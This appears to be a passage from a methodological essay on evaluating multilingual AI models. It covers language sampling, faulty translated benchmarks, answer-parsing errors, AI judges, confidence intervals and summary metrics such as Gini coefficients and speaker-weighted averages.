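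A developer that claims to support 100 or more languages may have to start by testing a sample. The sample should cover different families and scripts, and include languages with little data from more than one family. Enevoldsen and colleagues included Icelandic, Danish, Dutch, German and English, which are related but have very different amounts of text. If every low-resource language in a sample were also unrelated to English, nobody could tell whether the lack of data or the difference from English was causing the low scores. Within each group, it is better to pick languages at random than to take those with a ready-made test, because the usual choices can make a model look much better than it is.

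### What if testing every language costs too much?

Testing hundreds of languages on every task is expensive, and developers could reasonably object that nobody can afford it. Running the model is a small part of the cost. Enevoldsen and colleagues used 180 hours of computing on a single high-end chip to collect answers for about 770 combinations of model and language, or roughly a quarter of an hour each. Most of the work went into the questions, which 24 native speakers translated and checked with the help of AI models, and such speakers are hard to find for many languages.

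Testing a random sample of languages is an easy way to find out whether there is a problem. Suppose a system fails in 12 of the 119 languages its developer claims. A random sample of 20 languages has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 12, and includes two on average. The developer would learn that roughly a tenth of the languages fail, but couldn't identify most of them because about ten of the 12 would still be untested.

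Another option is to predict the missing scores, which works quite well for some purposes. Enevoldsen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts scores from the size of each AI system, whether it reasons before answering, how much web text each language has and how much the language's grammar differs from that of English. They then left out one language at a time and predicted its scores. On average, the predictions were off by 3.2 points for a language's mean score across all the systems, and by 6 points for a particular system's score in that language. Adding results from ten question templates in the language cut the error for a particular system to 4.2 points.

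The language features predict which languages are hard much better than they predict which system will fail in a given language. They accounted for 92% of the differences in difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual systems did in particular languages. This method predicted that Apertus-70B, an open-weight model, would score 75% in English, but it scored 23%. A buyer choosing a system needs to know about gaps like this. None of the 15 languages has as little text as Santali or Ekpeye, so the errors could be much larger for languages like those.

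Predicting from published results is harder. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that searches a set of papers to estimate a score missing from them. Over six tasks, its estimates were off by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. It correctly predicted which model or language would do best only 21.6% of the time. It beat the five other systems in the comparison. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, so it might do better with a newer model.

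A third shortcut is to test translation and treat the result as a sign of other abilities, since translation tests already exist in about 200 languages. Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) checked this with 14 models and nine benchmarks in *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*. Phi-4, a mid-sized Microsoft model, mostly did well on other tasks in the languages it translated well. The median correlation was 0.91 with the best translation measure.

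The median match across all the translation measures was weaker for school arithmetic (0.72) and for exam questions about local knowledge (0.62). One of the strongest results, 0.94 for reading comprehension in 115 languages, may be partly due to the reading passages coming from the same collection as the translation test. Issaka and colleagues recommend translation as a first screen, followed by proper tests where they are most needed, and say it can't replace those tests.

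These methods can help decide what to test first. But a language with only a predicted score is still untested, so that score shouldn't go into a results table as if it had been measured. Even a very small test is better than a prediction at catching a complete failure. If a system has to write its own answers and gets all 20 questions wrong, its true accuracy is very unlikely to be above 14%. Twenty questions and a native speaker to mark the answers would cost a large developer very little for each language it claims to support.

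## Checking that a language's score can be trusted

A mistranslated question, or a scoring program that fails to recognize correct answers, can give a low score to a system that works well. Other faults raise scores, so high scores need checking too.

### Faulty questions and misread answers

MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators translated from English into ten other languages. Google researchers tested eleven models on it for *Mind the Gap... or Not?*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 97.6% in English, but only 80.0% and 82.4% in French. Both did much better in Swahili than in French, although they must have been trained on far more French text.

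Much of the gap came from the program that extracted the final number from each response. It followed English conventions, deleting commas and treating a full stop as a decimal point. When a French response gave two thousand as "2.000", the program read it as 2 and marked it wrong.

The questions had faults as well. In German, "every second glass costs only 60% of the price" had become "each additional glass", and a question about how many girls were not in the Girl Scouts asked how many were. Some faults were already in the English. One problem describes Kim's cleaning business and then asks how much profit Lucas will make. The researchers reworded 22 of the English questions and retranslated those that most of the strong models got wrong. They then measured the effect of each correction:

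| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original test | 97.6% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
| French, original test | 80.0% | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| French, better number reading only | 90.0% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| French, corrected questions only | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97.2% |
| French, both corrections | 98.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| English, both corrections | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

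GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, which is three questions out of 250. Correcting how the scoring read numbers was enough on its own to raise the French score by 10 points, so 25 of the 50 French answers marked wrong were right. Anyone who had read a handful of those answers would probably have noticed the scoring error.

The faults also distorted comparisons between models. Claude mostly wrote numbers in a form the program could read, so it lost fewer points than GPT-5. Its lead over GPT-5 in French was 8.4 points on the original test and 1.6 points on the corrected one. In Bengali, Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2%, far below the 74.0% of the smaller Gemma 3 12B, mainly because it often wrote its answers in Bengali digits. With both corrections, the 27B model scored 91.2%.

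Some gaps were real. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored 22 points lower in Swahili than in English on the original test and still scored 18.4 points lower on the corrected one.

The corrections may inflate the models' scores a little. The researchers retranslated or reworded questions until models could solve them, which could have made some genuinely hard questions easier. The method also needs models that already do well in a language, so it can't find the faulty questions in one like Ekpeye, where every system does badly.

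The usual sign of a faulty test is that strong systems from different developers all do badly in a language they should know well, and fail on the same questions. When all systems are weak in a language, this sign is missing, so someone who speaks the language has to read the questions.

### Leaked test questions

MGSM has been public since 2022, so some models have probably been trained on its questions, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on a question may reproduce the answer from memory instead of working it out.

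Contamination can make a language look better or worse than it should. A model may get a high score in a language it handles badly if the translated test has leaked into its training data. If mainly the English version has leaked, the English score rises and every other language looks weak by comparison. The Google researchers raise this second possibility for MGSM but didn't test for it.

The best check is to test the system on a fresh set of similar questions. A large drop suggests that the old score was too high, but the new questions may be harder. Testing in several languages helps tell these explanations apart, because harder questions should lower the scores in all of them, while a leak of the old questions in one language would mainly affect that language's score.

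### Faulty reference translations

Translation scores depend on the reference translations as well as the system. The reference translations in the FLORES benchmarks have a reported quality score above 90%. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check the first 50 sentences of FLORES+.

| Language | Correct sentences, out of 50 | Sentences with critical errors | Quality score |
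|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76% |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70% |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64% |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40% |

A critical error makes a translation unfit for use. For example, in one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic is building up. In the Jinghpaw version, the police tell them to move sideways and organise the houses blocking the way. Some of the English was hard to translate because Jinghpaw, a language of Myanmar's tropical and subtropical north, has no word for spring as a season and no accepted term for a pit stop.

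The comparison with 90% is only rough, because the makers of FLORES didn't explain how they calculated their quality score. Taguchi and colleagues devised their own, with three points for a correct sentence, two for a minor error, one for a major error and none for a critical one. On a second scale, which counts errors per word, Asante Twi reached 94% and the other three languages scored between 71% and 86%. The study was also small, with fifty sentences and one judge per language. But only one Jinghpaw sentence was judged correct, and a second judge would be unlikely to raise that to 45, or 90% of the sample.

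Errors in the references can lower the scores of good translations. In South Azerbaijani, 29 of the 50 sentences had spelling mistakes, and the annotator repeatedly noted a missing invisible character that keeps certain letters apart. A system would lose points for spelling these words correctly.

Taguchi and colleagues also trained a version of NLLB-200 further on Jinghpaw stories. Its BLEU score for translation from English rose from 4.2 to 12.2 on other stories from the same collection and from 17.0 to 24.4 on dialogues from a textbook. On FLORES+, the score fell from 11.0 to 2.3. Someone who relied on FLORES+ would have rejected the model that was better at stories and conversation. The bad references may be only part of the reason for the drop, since training on stories could well make a model worse at the news and travel text in FLORES+.

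Another of their experiments is less convincing. They suspected that a system could score points on FLORES+ just by copying names from the English. To test this, they made fake translations consisting of the names in each sentence followed by the word "dummy" 50 times, to avoid BLEU's penalty for short outputs. They call the average BLEU score of 0.29 non-trivial, but their other BLEU scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, where 0.29 is close to zero. The padding lowers the score, so names may count for more in a real translation, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

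### Questions about another country

A perfectly translated question can still be a poor test of a system's ability in that language. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) had 200 annotators review 2,850 questions from MMLU, an English benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They found that 28% required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. Of the questions tagged with a region, 85% were about North America or Europe. One is about voting behaviour in the United States. A system that gets it wrong in Yoruba may read Yoruba well but know little about American elections.

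Singh and colleagues published the test in 42 languages and labelled the reviewed questions as culturally sensitive or culturally agnostic (neutral). They then ranked 14 models on each group and compared those rankings with the ones for all the reviewed questions. The models moved a total of 3.7 places per language on average on the neutral questions and 7.3 on the culturally sensitive ones. Even the larger figure is only about half a place per model, although some models moved three places in languages such as Chinese and German.

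Culture may not explain all of the changes in ranking. The culturally sensitive questions come mostly from the humanities and social sciences, and the neutral ones include most of the science and medicine. A model that is good at history and weak at chemistry would change rank for that reason alone. Reporting the two groups separately, as Singh and colleagues recommend, is still useful because readers can then see whether a low score comes mainly from questions about distant places.

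The labels can't show how well a system knows the speakers' own country, because all the questions come from an English test. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) compared machine-translated MMLU with tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests and measured how closely the two tests in each pair agreed on the models' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

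Agreement was 0.89 for a Swedish set of university entrance and professional licensing exams, and the top five models were the same on both tests. Agreement was only 0.51 for SwedishFacts, which tests knowledge of Swedish people and events.

Strong models tend to do well on everything, so some agreement is likely even between unrelated tests. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether a model's score on the translated test helped predict its score on the native one, once they accounted for the model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly helped in four of the seven pairs, including one with a Norwegian quiz that is largely about Norway. The evidence was weaker for a Danish citizenship test and a small set of Estonian exam questions, and they detected no benefit for SwedishFacts.

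Translated exams therefore seem a reasonable way to rank models on school subjects, at least in these five languages, but a poor way to judge their knowledge of local facts. SwedishFacts is the only native test that requires written answers, so its format may explain part of the result. Two tests can also rank models in the same order but give them different scores. If every model scored 20 points lower on local questions than on translated ones, the ranking would stay the same.

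### Why chrF++ scores can't be compared across languages

Suppose a system scores 60 on chrF++ when translating into French and 30 when translating into Wolof. The Wolof translations are probably worse, but the scores don't show by how much, because the same score can correspond to different translation quality in different target languages.

One reason is the writing system. chrF++ counts matching runs of up to six characters. Six characters make up roughly one English word but several Chinese ones, so a long run is much harder to match in Chinese. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) notes that chrF, the version without word matching, behaves much like BLEU in Chinese and Japanese. It also notes an effect in scripts that write vowels as marks on consonants or mostly leave them out.

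*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested whether automatic measures give equally good translations the same score in different languages. GPT-4o inserted serious errors, such as an omission or a mistranslation, into FLORES+ references in nine languages, and native speakers filtered the results. Combining the errors produced translations with zero to five errors each, so it was known which ones were equally good. The paper then used nine automatic measures, including chrF++, to score them. Translations of equal quality got different scores in different languages, and the scores fell at different rates as errors accumulated. The paper proposes rescaling each language's scores to a common range, but this requires a similar set of known errors for every language.

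The bottom of the scale is also above zero in practice. In *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages in the Prompt*, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) paired reference translations with the wrong sentences and scored them as if they were a system's output. These unrelated sentences got 11.5 in English and 9.3 to 10.8 in four languages of Russia. Scores in the lowest tier of Meta's BOUQuET test are roughly the same, at 8 to 15.

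Scores well above this floor can also be worthless. When the model Qwen3.8-27B translated 68 sentences from Erzya, one of the four languages, into English, it scored 20.2, but an expert linguist accepted none of the translations. For Komi-Zyrian it scored 29.9, and the linguist accepted eight.

chrF++ is more useful for comparing results in the same target language. Chelombitko and Hämäläinen had both scores and expert judgements for twelve sets of translations into English, and the two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.98. A developer can therefore use chrF++ to see whether a new version translates better into Wolof, but not to decide whether Wolof or French needs more work.

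### AI judges in low-resource languages

Many evaluators now use a language model to mark answers that a simple program can't. But this judge may also be weak in the language being tested. It may miss a grammatical error or accept fluent nonsense, and it is least reliable in the languages for which human judges are hardest to find.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known correct answers in at least one language, but not always in the languages where this was needed. One team built a judge to evaluate dialogue in five languages but checked it only in English. Eight papers reported no check, including one in which GPT-4o was the only judge of text in Nepali.

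The survey also covers tests of language models used as judges. Fu and Liu (2025) found an average agreement of about 0.3 across 25 languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges were least consistent in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor more multilingual training directly solved this. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Newer judges may be better, but an evaluator would have to test them to know.

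Generous marking is a serious problem for this kind of test because it hides failures. Judge models also tend to give higher marks to their own writing, and in a language that few models support, the judge and the system may well be the same model. The remedy is to have speakers of each language mark a sample of the same answers. If their marks differ from the judge's, having the same judge mark more answers won't help.

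### How much a small test can show

If a system gets none of 100 answers right, its true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. The true rate is therefore below about 3%, with 95% confidence. For n failures out of n, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system gets all five of its test answers in a language wrong, its true accuracy could still be as high as 45%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit. With only one answer, as for two of the scripts in *GlotOCR Bench*, the limit after a wrong answer is 95%.

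Detecting a small difference between scores takes even more questions. Suppose a system scores 90% in one language and 86% in another, with 250 questions in each. The standard errors are 1.9 and 2.2 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.9² + 2.2²), or 2.9 points. A gap usually has to be about twice its standard error to be distinguished from chance, so four points is too small. With about 500 questions per language, a four-point gap would reach that threshold.

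That calculation assumes different questions in each language. If both languages have the same 250 questions, an evaluator can compare the answers one by one. Suppose the ten-question gap comes from ten questions the system got wrong only in the second language, with matching results on all the others. Chance is then a poor explanation, because ten differences would all fall in the same direction by chance only about once in 500 tries. If the system instead got 20 questions wrong only in the second language and ten wrong only in the first, the gap is the same but the evidence is much weaker. An evaluator can therefore detect smaller differences with parallel tests, but only by keeping the result for every question.

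For measures without a simple formula for the margin of error, such as chrF++, evaluators can use a *bootstrap interval*. A program draws 250 items at random from the 250 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a score of 86%, it would run from about 82% to 90%.

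A bootstrap doesn't work when every answer is wrong. If all five answers in a test are wrong, every redrawn set also scores zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula for n failures gives a more realistic interval of 0% to 45%.

An ordinary bootstrap also leaves out the randomness in a system's own answers. In the question-answering test by Sälevä and colleagues, generating new answers to the same questions typically moved a score by 0.4 to 0.8 points, while redrawing the questions moved it by 0.6 to 1.2. For their test of finding names in text, they estimate that a difference of less than three or four points on a single dataset could be noise. No interval of this kind accounts for mistranslated questions or bad reference answers, so a large test with these faults gives a narrow interval around a wrong score.

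### Why the lowest score looks worse than it is

Suppose a system's true accuracy is 80% in each of 50 languages, and every language has 100 questions. Each score then has a standard error of four percentage points. The lowest of the 50 scores will be around 71% by luck alone, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the system has a problem in that language. With 1,000 questions per language, the lowest score would be around 77%.

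Even when the system's ability really does differ between languages, the lowest-scoring language usually ranks last partly because the system is weaker in it and partly because its test happened to include more questions the system gets wrong. The lowest score therefore tends to understate the system's ability in that language, especially when the benchmark covers many languages with few questions in each.

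Retesting the few lowest-scoring languages on new questions helps separate bad luck from real failure. If a language scored 71% mostly because of bad luck, its score will return to about 80%, since the same luck is unlikely to repeat, while a score that reflects a real failure will stay low. Without a retest, a developer may also announce that a fix has worked when the score would have risen anyway.

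### A sequence of checks

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive. The first three need no speaker of the language.

| Check | What to report if the score fails |
|---|---|
| Work out the 95% interval for each language | The interval and the number of items, with "too few items to tell" if the interval is too wide to be useful |
| Look at 20 answers marked wrong for misread numbers, formats or scripts | The scores before and after correcting the marking in every language |
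| For translation, score references paired with the wrong sentences | This floor beside the score, and no claim of ability if the two are close |
| Ask a speaker to check 50 questions or references | The share with faults, and the score on the sound ones |
| Have speakers mark a sample of the AI judge's answers | How often they agreed with the judge in that language, or "judge not checked" |
| Separate questions that depend on a particular culture or region | Both scores, and which countries the questions are about |
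| Retest the lowest-scoring languages on new questions | Both results, with the retest as the better estimate |

A language that fails a check should stay in the table, with the reason it failed beside its score. Evaluators should also run the same checks on a few high-scoring languages. If they look for faults only where scores are low, they will miss errors that inflate the system's scores.

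## Choosing summary figures that keep weak languages in view

Even a full per-language report needs a short summary, and some summary figures reveal a failed language while others hide it. To compare these figures, suppose that three systems answer questions in the same five languages, with English listed first. System A scores 95%, 94%, 93%, 90% and 8%. System B scores 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 62%. System C scores 5% in every language.

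| Figure | How to calculate it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of the scores, divided by the number of languages | 76 | 74 | 5 |
| Lowest score | Minimum | 8 | 62 | 5 |
| Languages at 70% or above | Count | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Languages at 60% or above | Count | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Best-to-worst gap | Highest score minus lowest | 87 | 18 | 0 |
| Average gap to English | Mean of English minus each other language, with negative gaps set to 0 | 23.8 | 7.5 | 0 |
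| Standard deviation | Square root of the mean squared distance from the mean | 34.0 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | Mean difference between two languages, divided by twice the mean score | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Gini-adjusted mean | Mean × (1 − Gini coefficient) | 61.8 | 70.8 | 5 |

A is ahead of B only on the mean. Lower is better for the two gaps, the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient, so C gets a perfect result on all four even though it is useless in every language.

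### The lowest score

The worst-language score is the only figure in the table that always falls to the level of a single failing language, however many languages the test covers. But it ignores every other language, and it is noisy because it comes from one language's test set.

Averaging the lowest few languages is steadier. *ML-SUPERB 2.0* (2024), a speech-recognition benchmark, gives the character error rate (CER) of the single worst language beside the average over all languages. For a later competition, described by Chen, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge*, the organisers used the average of each system's 15 worst languages out of 149. Here are three of the models they tested and one of the competition entries:

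| System | Mean CER | Mean CER, 15 worst languages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalTech entry | 27.4% | 82.5% | 23.9 |
| XEUS | 40.2% | 82.5% | 25.2 |
| Whisper | 43.2% | 122.9% | 41.0 |
| XLSR 53 | 51.9% | 92.8% | 19.4 |

OpenAI's Whisper has a lower mean error than XLSR 53 but does far worse in its 15 worst languages, where it makes more errors than there are characters in the text. The comparison is not quite even, because Chen and colleagues trained XLSR 53 further on about an hour of speech per language but ran Whisper as released. Whisper's error rate was 40.7% in languages it had seen in training and 76.2% in the others. That explains the failures, but anyone who uses Whisper as released will still run into them.

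The TalTech entry made a third fewer errors than XEUS on average, but the two were level on their 15 worst languages. *TalTech Systems for the Interspeech 2025 ML-SUPERB 2.0 Challenge* (2025) reports that the entry ranked first on the mean, fourth on the 15 worst languages and fifth on the standard deviation. Without the score for the 15 worst languages, readers would have had no sign that the average gain did not extend to the weakest languages.

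The organisers ranked the systems on each of six measures and averaged the ranks to get one overall ranking. They didn't average the raw scores because some measures vary over a much wider range than others and would have dominated the result. But ranks discard the size of a lead, so winning by 0.1 points counts as much as winning by 30.

### Counting languages above a threshold

A count is easy to understand, and it can't rise just because strong languages get stronger. But it depends heavily on the threshold. A and B tie at 70%, B is ahead at 60%, and A is ahead at 80%, with four languages to B's one. A developer who sees the scores before choosing the threshold can often choose one that puts their preferred system ahead.

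Evaluators should therefore set the threshold first, based on what users need. Reporting two thresholds is better, as Meta's researchers did when they counted "passable" and "good" languages. A count also doesn't show how badly the remaining languages fail. With a 70% threshold, B's 62% and A's 8% count equally as failures.

Some evaluators set the threshold relative to the best language. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) tests hidden signals that let a program recognise AI-written text, and counts the languages that score below 80% of the best one. By that rule, the threshold is 76% for A and 64% for B, so each has one underserved language, while C has none. This count alone can mislead, but the audit also shows every language's result and gives the mean together with the worst-served language.

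Its fourth measure splits the inequality into a part between language families and a part within them. This could help a developer decide what to fix, since a gap between whole families calls for a different remedy from one that affects scattered languages.

### Gaps to the best language and to English

Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, use the gap between the best and worst languages as a main measure beside the average. Their benchmark has 500 questions in each of 31 languages, written separately for each language about topics its speakers are likely to know. These are four of their results, based on half the questions:

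| Model | Average | Best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 2.5% | 8.0 |

The first three models are practically tied on the average, but GPT-4o's gap is 14 points wider than Gemini's. Qwen's gap is by far the smallest because its scores were low in every language and could not fall much further. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore advise reading the gap together with the average.

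Because each language has its own questions, part of each gap may come from differences in how hard the questions are. Tagalog, for example, was the second-easiest language on average, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect its questions were simpler.

A gap to English is useful for a developer who wants other languages to catch up with English. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, calculate it as

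GAP = Σ max(English score − language's score, 0) / (n − 1)

where the sum covers every language except English and n is the number of languages including English. Their benchmark covers ten tasks in 17 languages. Larger models nearly always had higher averages, but in most model families the larger model had the smaller gap in only slightly more than half of the tasks. Google's Gemma 2 had a smaller gap in its 9-billion-parameter version than in its 27-billion one on most tasks.

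The gap can grow without any language getting worse. If B's English score rose from 80% to 95% and nothing else changed, its average gap to English would triple from 7.5 to 22.5 points. If its English score fell to 62% instead, the gap would shrink to zero, although nobody would be better off. So the *BenchMAX* result shows that making a model larger doesn't reliably even out its performance across languages, but it doesn't show that larger models do worse in weaker languages.

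The average gap to English also depends on the English score being right. In *MultiLoKo*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because it did not give its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Its average gap to English therefore could not exceed 4.8 points, even though its best and worst languages were 47.6 points apart.

### The standard deviation and the Gini coefficient

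The standard deviation uses every score, not just the highest and lowest. But it treats a language far above the mean the same as one far below it, so raising B's English score to 95% would increase B's standard deviation from 6.3 to 10.6. In the speech competition, XLSR 53 had the lowest standard deviation of the nine models that the organisers ran themselves, but only the fifth-lowest mean error.

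Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Song, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *GlobalBench*, apply it to languages by sorting the scores from lowest (y₁) to highest (yₙ) and calculating

G = [n + 1 − 2 × Σ(n + 1 − i)yᵢ / Σyᵢ] / n

For A, the weighted sum is 5 × 8 + 4 × 90 + 3 × 93 + 2 × 94 + 1 × 95 = 962, and the plain sum is 380. The result is (6 − 2 × 962 / 380) / 5, or 0.19.

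Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022) proposed this use of the coefficient in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*. They prefer it to the standard deviation and the range because those depend on the scale of the scores, have no upper limit and are sensitive to outliers. The objection about outliers is odd here, since a failed language is an outlier that readers need to know about. The range and the standard deviation also do have an upper limit when scores run from 0 to 100.

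In a large benchmark, the Gini coefficient can hide one failing language much as the mean does. If a system scores 94% in 99 languages and 4% in one, its coefficient is about 0.01, close to the 0 that indicates perfect equality.

The Gini coefficient also ignores the level of the scores. Halving all of B's scores would leave its coefficient at 0.04. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) raise this objection after testing seven open-weight models in 63 languages. Even for the model with the lowest Gini coefficient, the average gap between its best and worst languages was about a third of its mean score.

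The coefficient also depends on the scale used. A's is 0.19 when calculated from the share of correct answers but 0.59 when calculated from the share of wrong ones. Points from guessing make a system look more equal, because adding the same amount to every score lowers the coefficient. If B's scores came from four-choice questions, correcting them for guessing would raise its coefficient from 0.04 to 0.07.

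A high coefficient may also reflect missing test data rather than unequal performance. Khanuja and colleagues calculated theirs over English and India's 22 official languages, including those with no test data. Their test of whether one sentence follows from another covered only English, Hindi and Urdu. The three models they highlight averaged between 74.1% and 78.7%, and all had a coefficient of 0.88. The researchers took the unchanged coefficient as a sign that better models had not reduced the disparity between languages.

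But if 20 of 23 languages count as zero, the coefficient is at least 20/23, or about 0.87, even when the other three score the same. Almost all of the 0.88 therefore came from the missing tests. A report should give the number of untested languages separately and calculate the coefficient only over the tested ones.

A measure named after the economist Amartya Sen multiplies the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient, which avoids rewarding uniform failure. If someone repeatedly draws two languages at random, allowing the same one twice, the measure equals the average of the lower score in each pair. B scores 70.8, A 61.8 and C only 5. In the example with 100 languages, however, the measure is 92.2, barely below the mean of 93.1, so it can't replace the lowest score.

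### Weighting languages by their speakers

A developer may care more about how many people a system serves than about how many languages. The speaker-weighted average in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* starts from each language's *utility* (u), its score divided by the best achievable score. With n as the number of speakers and τ as the exponent, the full formula is

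M = Σ(n^τ × u) / Σ(n^τ)

Suppose the five languages have 500, 300, 200, 80 and 20 million speakers, and the best achievable score is 100%. Here are the results as percentages:

| τ | Weight of the fifth language | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (languages count equally) | 20% | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.4 | 8.5% | 86.2 | 76.2 |
| 1 (speakers count equally) | 1.8% | 92.4 | 78.0 |

Weighting by speakers widens A's lead from two points to more than 14 and further hides its failure in its fifth language. At τ = 1, raising A's score in that language from 8% to 62% would add only one point to its average, about the same as raising its English score from 95% to 97%.

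The value of τ also changes which languages look most in need of work. At τ = 1, the priorities include Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, because even a small improvement reaches many people. Intermediate values favour populous but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Values close to 0 favour languages with very few speakers, such as Itelmen in Russia and Warlpiri in Australia. Song and colleagues use τ = 0.4 for their list of under-served languages to balance these extremes, but they don't derive it from anything.

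Weighting languages by their number of speakers can give a very different score from weighting them equally. For finding names in text, *GlobalBench* gives a utility of 0.45 when weighted by speakers and 0.007 when 6,671 languages count equally. The second figure is so low largely because only 60 of the languages had any test data for this task, and the rest counted as zero. The average over those 60 is about 0.74.

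Weighting can also change which method looks better. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of getting a language model to withhold answers that are probably wrong. One had the model criticise its own answer in English, whatever the language of the question. This method ranked second when scores were weighted by number of speakers and fourth when languages counted equally, and it had the highest Gini coefficient. A reader who saw only the first ranking could easily miss that it helped some languages much less than others.

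### Who should count for how much?

Compared with B, A is 15 to 17 points more accurate for 1.08 billion speakers and 54 points less accurate for the other 20 million. Whether that makes A better is a moral question that can't be settled by arithmetic. Choudhury and Deshpande set out several moral principles for choices like this.

Counting every speaker equally favours A, and it seems hard to justify giving people less weight because they speak a widely used language. But adding up test points is a crude way to measure how much a system helps people. Going from 80% to 95% may only make a system more convenient, while going from 62% to 8% makes it useless. Many speakers of the larger languages probably also have other systems to choose from.

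Counting every language equally also favours A here, but only narrowly. Choudhury and Deshpande distinguish between a language as a group of people and a language as an entity with its own vocabulary and grammar. They argue that the second view fits current benchmarks better, because a test score describes how a system handles a language, not how useful the language's speakers find the system. However, equal counting gives a speaker of a small language far more weight than a speaker of a large one. The result also depends on where the evaluator draws the line between a language and a dialect.

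The third position gives priority to the worst-off. Choudhury and Deshpande favour a version based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls, which selects the system with the highest minimum score. If two systems tie, the second-lowest scores decide, and so on. This rule selects B. They argue that people value multilingual models largely for what the models offer languages with little data, so it makes little sense to choose a model in a way that lets those languages fail.

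They also give an argument that doesn't depend on sympathy for small languages. Suppose a developer has to choose a system before knowing how much each language will matter. In the worst case, all the weight falls on the system's weakest language, so A could score as low as 8 but B no lower than 62, which makes B the safer choice.

Applied strictly, this rule gives strange results. A system that scored 63% in all five languages would rank above B, although four languages would score 11 to 17 points lower and the fifth only one point higher. Choudhury and Deshpande review published results with a similar problem. On a test of finding names in text, the model XLM-R averaged 65.4 with a minimum of 1.3, and MMTE averaged 58.3 with a minimum of 3.9. Under the rule, MMTE would be chosen for its 2.6-point higher minimum, even though its average is about seven points lower and neither model is useful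 at scores that low.

The Gini-adjusted mean is a more moderate version that gives extra weight to low scores without ignoring the others. It ranks B (70.8) above C, which scores 63% everywhere. Insisting on equality for its own sake is harder to defend, because it would favor C. Choudhury and Deshpande warn that requiring equal scores can lead to choosing a model that is worse overall.

Some critics of multilingual models instead ask what caused a gap. On one such view, a gap is acceptable if it reflects how much work people put into collecting data for each language, but not if it comes from luck, such as a language's resemblance to English. This view at least separates causes that call for different remedies. But speakers of a language with no digital text usually had no say in where researchers and companies spent their money, so they probably don't deserve a worse system.

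The choice of principle matters less often than this disagreement suggests. XLM-R had the highest average on all nine tests in the set that includes the names test, and the highest minimum on six of them. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend that researchers first check whether an unusually high or low score comes from an unreliable test, and then state which principle they are using.

### Comparing scores with what other models achieve

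A score of 30% may be a failure in French but the best any model has managed in a language with very little text. Hu and colleagues adjust for this by defining fairness as equal opportunity, meaning that a fair model performs as well in each language as that language's resources realistically allow.

Their statistical model estimates the score that a typical model would get in each language on each task, which they call the performance potential. The *performance realisation ratio* is

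ratio = actual score / performance potential

A ratio of 1.1 means that the model scored 10% higher than expected. To measure unevenness, Hu and colleagues divide the standard deviation of a model's ratios by their mean. By this measure, they found that two older models, mBERT and mT5-Base, were more even than GPT-4 despite lower averages, so higher overall performance need not bring greater fairness.

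The ratio is good for spotting a model that does unusually badly in a particular language. It's less suitable for judging whether speakers are well served, because the potential is based on the models' own scores. If every model scores about 5% in a language, one that scores 5% has a ratio of 1 and appears to have fulfilled its potential.

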